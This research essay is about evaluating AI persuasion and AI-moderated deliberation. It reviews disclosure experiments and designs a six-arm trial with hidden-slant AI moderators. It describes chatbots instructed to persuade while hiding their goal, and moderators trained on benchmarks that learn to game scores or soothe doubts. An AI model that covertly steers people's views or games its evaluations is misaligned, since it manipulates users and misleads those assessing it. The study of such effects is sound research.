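People can't properly judge how their view changed if they don't know what the chatbot was trying to do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) show how much this knowledge matters in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. In their experiment, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Beforehand, one group saw no notice, another saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would defend and the order to hide its goal.

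Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no notice, 13.1 among those who saw the label and 6.3 among those who saw the chatbot's instructions. The label probably made no difference because at least 98% of people in every group recognised that they were talking to an AI chatbot. People who saw the instructions rated the conversation as more manipulative than people who saw only the label did, by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale, and rated the campaign's methods as less acceptable. The chatbot had the same instructions in every group, so approval from people who haven't seen them is weak evidence that the method was acceptable.

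These participants learned about the instructions before they talked to the chatbot, and they reported arguing against it more in their minds. The experiment therefore shows how advance disclosure helps people resist persuasion. To find out whether people stand by a change of mind, researchers have to disclose the influence afterwards and ask again.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* tested whether people would stand by a choice that cost them money. Its 2,012 participants each chose an e-book, then could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, depending on the condition. The researchers then told them which books the experiment had been promoting and let them choose again. Where a chatbot had actively promoted the sponsored books, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points. If 35% kept it at first, that is a net loss of about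 one in seven of them.

The researchers conclude that people largely sustained their choices after learning about the persuasion. But participants were choosing between their book and a dollar, so someone could keep a book she was steered towards because she would rather have a book than a dollar, even if she would have picked a different one without the chatbot. Letting people choose again from the whole catalogue would have better tested whether they endorsed their choice. The 5-point figure also includes people who picked unsponsored books, so it doesn't show how many of those who followed the chatbot's advice changed their minds.

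Results from one condition suggest that the debriefing itself had an effect. In that condition, participants were warned from the start that the chatbot would promote certain books, and those books were labeled "Sponsored". The share who kept their book still fell by 5.0 points, about as much as among people who had received no warning. Many may have missed or forgotten the labels. Others may have reacted to a researcher telling them, in effect, that someone had influenced them.

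### Endorsement that the influence produced

A person might learn everything about the influence and still approve of it because it changed the standards by which she judges. Alice, the imaginary user whose assistant soothed away her worries about fast food, could read the assistant's full instructions and feel grateful. Disclosure works best against influence that depends on secrecy, and Alice's new attitude no longer depends on it.

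In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), interviewers first asked people for their own account of their conversations with a chatbot, then revealed its hidden strategies in stages, because knowing the strategies could have changed how people remembered the conversations. A researcher could similarly ask the woman why she supports basic income before telling her about the chatbot's instructions. If she first credits the cost estimate but says after the disclosure that she had always cared about poverty, she may be protecting her view by finding a new reason for it.

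If a chatbot has persuaded a participant to support basic income, she should also hear the best case against it before she says whether she stands by her new view. Committed opponents of basic income could write that case, and she could read it alone, so that her answer doesn't depend on a second chatbot's charm. A strong case will move some people whether or not they talked to the chatbot, so a control group that never did should read it too. If support falls by 1 point in both groups, the opposing case is persuasive, but the fall isn't a sign that the chatbot's arguments were unusually weak. If support falls by 2 points among the chatbot's users and by 1 point in the control group, some of the users' new support probably depended on not having heard the other side.

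Even informed approval has limits when the person's values have changed. Alice could accept every fact in an excellent article on the risks of fast food and still not want to eat differently. Her approval would be informed but still a product of the influence, so her earlier views on acceptable influence also matter.

### Who asks the question

The chatbot that changed the woman's mind shouldn't ask her whether she is glad about it. She may want to be polite, and it could word the question to invite a yes. A written survey or an interviewer who doesn't know which chatbot she talked to would avoid both problems.

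People can also feel pressure to express regret. Telling a participant that a chatbot "manipulated" her implies that she should express regret. Researchers could measure this pressure by randomly telling some participants only what the chatbot's instructions said and others that the instructions were manipulative. If regret is much more common in the second group, part of it is a response to the researcher's disapproval.

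Friends and family may have more influence on whether someone reports regret. If everyone the woman knows opposes basic income, she may say she regrets changing her view because it has caused arguments at home. Researchers could ask for her rating in private and ask separately what she would tell her friends. If she still gives basic income a 4 in private but tells her friends that the chatbot fooled her, her public regret is poor evidence that the chatbot fooled her.

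## Combining the measures in one study

A single trial can include a follow-up interview and the measures needed to interpret it. The interview can show that someone stands by a new view, but researchers also need to know what the person learned, whether they can state the other side's case, and whether an AI system with opposite instructions would have led similar people to the opposite view.

Suppose a city council is considering an £8 daily charge for driving into the centre. Residents disagree about facts, such as how much traffic the charge would remove, and about values, such as how to weigh cleaner air against the cost to people who drive to work.

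### Six arms

The researchers randomly assign residents to six groups, or arms. Residents in every arm except the survey-only one read the same briefing, which committed supporters and opponents of the charge have checked.

| Arm | What people do | Compare with | What the comparison isolates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survey only | Answer the questions | – | – |
| Reading | Read the briefing | Survey only | The effect of balanced information |
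| Human moderator | Read, then discuss in groups of five | Reading | The effect of adding a discussion |
| Neutral AI moderator | The same, with an AI moderator | Human moderator | The effect of replacing the human |
| AI favouring the charge | The same, with a hidden instruction | AI opposing the charge | How far views depend on the AI's side |
| AI opposing the charge | The same, with the opposite instruction | Neutral AI moderator | How far this slant moves people (likewise for the other slanted arm) |

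The survey-only arm matters because people's answers shift so much even without deliberation. Goyal and colleagues examined two online polls using τ, which would be 1 if everyone kept the same rank. The median τ for people who only filled in surveys was 0.296 in one poll and 0.385 in the other. For deliberators it was only slightly lower, at 0.248 and 0.327.

The human and AI moderators need the same rules. Under the Stanford guidelines that Gelauff and colleagues summarise, human moderators must not express opinions, add outside information or correct false statements. If the AI could correct a false claim about traffic and the human could not, the comparison would mix the effect of the moderator with the effect of fact-checking.

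The slanted moderators have the same visible duties and may use only the briefing and what members say. They also have hidden instructions to favour one side through the arguments they raise and the way they summarise. The trial therefore tests selective emphasis. It can't show what effect a moderator that invented evidence would have, but it avoids giving residents false information about a real decision.

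The discussion arms also spend an extra hour on the subject. The reading arm could spend that hour with the briefing. The researchers shouldn't use a writing exercise instead, because writing could itself change people's views. Li and colleagues found that people who reflected in writing held slightly more extreme views afterwards than people who had watched an irrelevant video (*d* = 0.14).

### What participants know, and when

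In the invitation, the researchers tell everyone that they may discuss a local policy with a human or AI moderator and that some details will be explained only at the end. Each group learns at the start whether its moderator is human or AI. The researchers don't yet reveal that some AI moderators favour a side, because the general warning that Orchinik and Rand tested roughly halved the effect of AI persuasion.

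Knowing that the moderator is an AI could change how people behave. Gilardi varied this separately by presenting the same bot to different groups as "Alex", "Alex (Moderator)" or "Alex (AI Moderator)". The six-arm trial can't separate the effect of the label from that of the moderator's behaviour, so it measures the effect of a moderator that people know is an AI.

The researchers disclose the instructions on the same day, after the main questions. Everyone reads a description of all six arms, the exact instructions for their own moderator if they had one, and the best case for and against the charge. The later survey can therefore measure only how much of the slant remains once people know about it. Waiting a month to disclose would show how long the slant lasts when nobody knows about it, but it would also leave about 1,100 residents unknowingly influenced on a live council decision.

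### The outcomes, in order

The first survey asks only for an opinion on the charge. Li and colleagues kept theirs equally short, so that the questions would not prompt people to reflect before the experiment began. After the reading or discussion, the researchers collect the other outcomes in this order:

1. Opinion on the charge, from 0 to 10, and how certain the person is.
2. Knowledge, including facts that are awkward for each side.
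3. The best reasons other people might give for and against the charge.
4. Ratings of considerations and a ranking of options, for the DRI.
5. A judgment about a new case, such as dearer parking permits for heavier cars, after writing down the principle behind their view of the charge.
6. Endorsement of their view and of how they reached it, once after the disclosure and again a month later.

The order matters because one question can supply the answer to another. The DRI statements list reasons on both sides, so people who saw them first could copy those reasons into their answers about the opposing case. A few questions about satisfaction come just before the disclosure because knowing what it reveals would affect the answers.

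*Beyond the Townhall* (2026), an experiment on urban planning, tests what people remember from written information before they talk to an AI, so it can examine whether that knowledge affects the conversation. In the trial about the charge, though, an early quiz might show people which facts to look out for in the discussion. The reading arm avoids that risk and still gives an estimate of what people learn from the briefing.

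A deliberative poll about schools in Omagh, Northern Ireland, provides a way to score the third outcome. *How Can You Think That?* (2013) describes how its organisers asked parents what reasons people might have for supporting and for opposing each proposal. If someone lists *p* reasons in favour and *a* against, the imbalance is

*b* = (*p* − *a*) / (*p* + *a*).

A resident who gives four reasons for the charge and one against has an imbalance of 0.6. If she can later give four for and three against, her imbalance falls to about 0.14, even if she supports the charge as firmly as before. But some of the reasons she lists may be weak, so the researchers could also ask opponents of the charge, who don't know which arm she was in, whether they would accept her version of their case.

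The survey-only and reading arms have no discussion groups, but the researchers can put participants in each arm into random sets of five just to calculate the DRI. They should do the same in the discussion arms, combining people from different discussion groups in each set, so that the scores are comparable across arms.

### How many people

Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 SD between two arms, with the usual 5% threshold for significance. If everyone answers independently, the number of people needed in each arm is

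*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 393,

where 1.96 comes from the threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the same figure.

People who have talked to each other don't answer independently. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together and pushed the groups further apart. A fifth member who has come to agree with the other four adds less information than a stranger would. If *m* is the group size and ρ is the correlation between members of the same group, the sample has to grow by a factor called the design effect:

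1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ = 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4.

Each discussion arm therefore needs 393 × 1.4, or about 550 people in 110 groups. This assumes that the correlation is 0.1. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.2. At 0.2, each arm would need about 707 people.

The analysis has to allow for similarity within groups, even though the researchers assign individuals at random rather than ready-made groups. Fu, Samii and Wang (2026), in *Inference for Group Interaction Experiments*, show that skipping this adjustment is safe only if members don't affect one another's answers, and in a discussion they do. People in the survey-only and reading arms count as groups of one, and 393 of them per arm are enough.

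The trial needs 4 × 550 + 2 × 393 = 2,986 people to finish. Li and colleagues recruited 1,465 people and lost a fifth of them, ending with 1,173. With a similar loss, this trial would have to start with about 3,730. In Omagh, 124 of the 568 people who took the first survey came to the event. At that rate, the organisers would have to interview about 17,000 residents. An online evening is less demanding than a long day in person, but a district the size of Omagh's, with nearly 48,000 inhabitants, still couldn't provide enough participants, though a large city might.

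Even a trial this large has limits:

- If the researchers name three main comparisons and divide the 5% threshold among them, each discussion arm needs about 735 people.
- A DQI score describes a whole group, so each arm has only 110 scores. That is enough to detect a difference of about 0.38 SD. The 0.31 SD benefit that Li and colleagues found would need about 164 groups per arm.
- If a quarter of participants miss the survey a month later, the smallest difference the trial can reliably detect rises from 0.2 to about 0.22 SD.

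The researchers should decide beforehand how small a gap between the two slanted arms they would treat as unimportant. They should conclude that views didn't depend on the AI's side only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the gap falls within that limit. With 550 people in each arm, the interval would extend about 0.14 SD either side of the estimate, so failing to find a significant gap would not prove that the AI's side made no difference.

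### Reading the results together

No single outcome settles whether people's judgment improved, but some combinations are much easier to interpret than others:

| Result | Most reasonable reading |
| --- | --- |
| Knowledge and statements of the opposing case improve with every AI moderator, and final opinions hardly depend on its side. | People's judgment probably improved, unless the briefing misled everyone. |
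| Opinions stay the same, but people state the opposing case better and apply their principles to the new case. | People's judgment probably improved without a change of mind. |
| Satisfaction rises, and opinions depend strongly on the AI's side. | The AI steered people, and they liked the process anyway. |
| Knowledge rises, but opinions depend on the AI's side until people read both cases. | People learned true facts from a one-sided selection, and the other side's case corrected the effect. |
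| The DRI rises, but people miss facts that are awkward for their group's view. | Reasons and choices fit together better around an incomplete picture. |
| Opinions move with the neutral AI and people endorse the change a month later, but knowledge and the other scores stay flat. | Ambiguous. |

The third result is plausible, since Parisi and colleagues found that AI facilitators could shift a group's decision without making its members less satisfied.

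The last result could come from good deliberation. Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, mapped who said what to whom at a nationally representative deliberative event. Well-justified arguments between people who engaged each other directly consistently predicted changes of opinion, but gains in knowledge did not. For example, a resident who already knew the facts might hear a nurse describe working night shifts and decide that the charge is unfair to people with no bus home, and a knowledge quiz would not record what the resident had gained.

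But the same scores would appear if the neutral AI had an unnoticed slant, or if people had followed the majority and grown used to their new view. Transcripts could help show whether people responded to good reasons or to the size of the majority. A slant built into the model would still be possible, because it could affect every group. The two slanted arms show how strongly people respond to a deliberate slant, but not whether the neutral AI has one.

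### Who agrees to take part

The people who agree to talk to an AI may differ from those who refuse. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 German adults about tasks in an online deliberation, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. Each person read descriptions of six tasks, and the researchers randomly attributed three to AI and three to humans. For tasks attributed to humans, 47.4% of answers showed interest in taking part, compared with 40.0% for tasks attributed to AI. The share expecting a good deliberation was 56.9% for human tasks and 47.5% for AI tasks.

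This gap did not vary with general attitudes to technology, but it was wider among people who saw greater risks in AI and small or absent among those who saw large benefits. Of the 761 people who said at least once that they had no interest in an AI-run format, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason.

Nobody in the survey received a real invitation, and saying no to an imaginary event has no consequences. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) also found a different result on a related question. Americans and Britons found political outreach less acceptable when AI carried it out, but were no less willing to participate. That study concerned contact from campaigns, so it doesn't contradict the German result.

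The researchers could test this with real behaviour by sending each person in a separate random sample one of two versions of an invitation, with and without a mention of AI, and comparing the acceptance rates. In the main trial every invitation mentions AI, so people who object to it can decline before the researchers assign anyone to an arm. This keeps the comparisons between arms fair, but they describe only residents willing to deal with an AI moderator. If most opponents of the charge also distrust AI, the final opinions won't represent the city's.

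### Unequal dropout

People who leave after assignment bias the comparison between arms more. Suppose a fifth of participants distrust AI and would rate the charge 4 out of 10 after any discussion, while everyone else would rate it 6. If everyone stays in the human-moderated arm, its average is 5.6. If half of those who distrust AI leave the AI arm, its average is about 5.8, even though the type of moderator didn't change anyone's rating.

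Li and colleagues found no significant difference in dropout between their conditions (*p* = 0.57). That is reassuring, but the conditions could still have lost different kinds of people. The researchers should compare the first-survey answers of those who left each condition, and try to get final opinions from everyone they assigned, including those who dropped out.

Dropout is a bigger problem when people deliberate in groups. If each person has a 5% chance of leaving and the researchers keep only complete groups, they lose about 14% of groups of three and 23% of groups of five. It would be better to let a group of five that loses one member carry on, and to include it in the analysis.

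### Guessing the purpose

Some participants will suspect that the study is about biased AI. They may resist the moderator more than they would in ordinary life, or report the change of mind they think the researchers want. Just before the disclosure, researchers should include survey questions on what participants thought the study was testing and which side, if any, they thought their moderator favoured.

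The researchers could report how many people in each arm guessed correctly, and check whether the gap between the slanted arms appears in answers that are harder to fake, such as those to the knowledge questions and the new case. They shouldn't remove everyone who guessed correctly. A clumsy slant is easier to spot, so this would remove more people from the slanted arms, and the groups would no longer be alike.

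### When the model changes

A developer may update a commercial model during the trial or withdraw it soon afterwards. Running all six arms in the same weeks stops an update from affecting some arms more than others. Using a fixed copy of an open model, as Li and colleagues did, lets other researchers repeat the experiment later.

Comparing studies is harder. If a trial two years later finds a smaller gap between the slanted arms, the new model may be less persuasive, or residents may have become warier of AI. Researchers could separate these explanations by running the old model alongside the new one, with people from the same sample. They also need to record changes to the software around the model. Gelauff and colleagues document the Stanford platform's main revisions so that readers can work out which features each deliberation used.

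### Turning the measures into a benchmark

A trial with 3,000 people is too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model, which is one reason to want a standard benchmark. In *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) call on machine learning researchers to develop benchmarks for deliberative quality. They list possible components, including the DQI, the DRI, knowledge gain, changes of opinion, agreement across party lines and the diversity of perspectives in a discussion. They also want standard tests of whether an AI system preserves people's agency, and independent evaluation of platforms that use such systems.

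The paper mainly criticizes judging AI systems by engagement or satisfaction. It argues that users may prefer validation to challenge, so a system built to satisfy them will undermine deliberation. It doesn't test a system trained this way.

The proposal doesn't say how to combine the components when their results conflict. Enríquez and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI's questions made people's positions less extreme by helping them see other perspectives rather than by improving their arguments. A benchmark that gave most weight to the quality of arguments would miss this benefit. Enríquez and colleagues also include consensus formation as a component, which a moderator could increase by pushing every group towards the same side. A benchmark should therefore also measure how far people's final views depend on the side the AI favours.

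A successful benchmark also gives developers a reason to train models on its scores, which may then stop measuring what they once did. A moderator trained to raise the DQI could learn to ask each person to say something kind about the last objection. That would raise scores for respecting counterarguments, whether or not anyone thought about the objection. A model trained on quiz scores could teach only the facts on the quiz, and one trained on later endorsement could learn to soothe people's doubts.

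De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small model that became more consistent without becoming more accurate, which suggests that this risk is real. Researchers could look for the same problem here by training one copy of a moderator on the DQI, leaving another untrained, and randomly assigning groups to each. If the trained copy raises the DQI by 0.3 SD but its groups do no better at stating the opposing case or judging the new case, the training has probably changed how people write more than how they think.

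The test works only if the developer doesn't train the model on the other outcomes. Researchers could write new quiz questions and cases after the developer has finished training the model, and publish them only after the trial.
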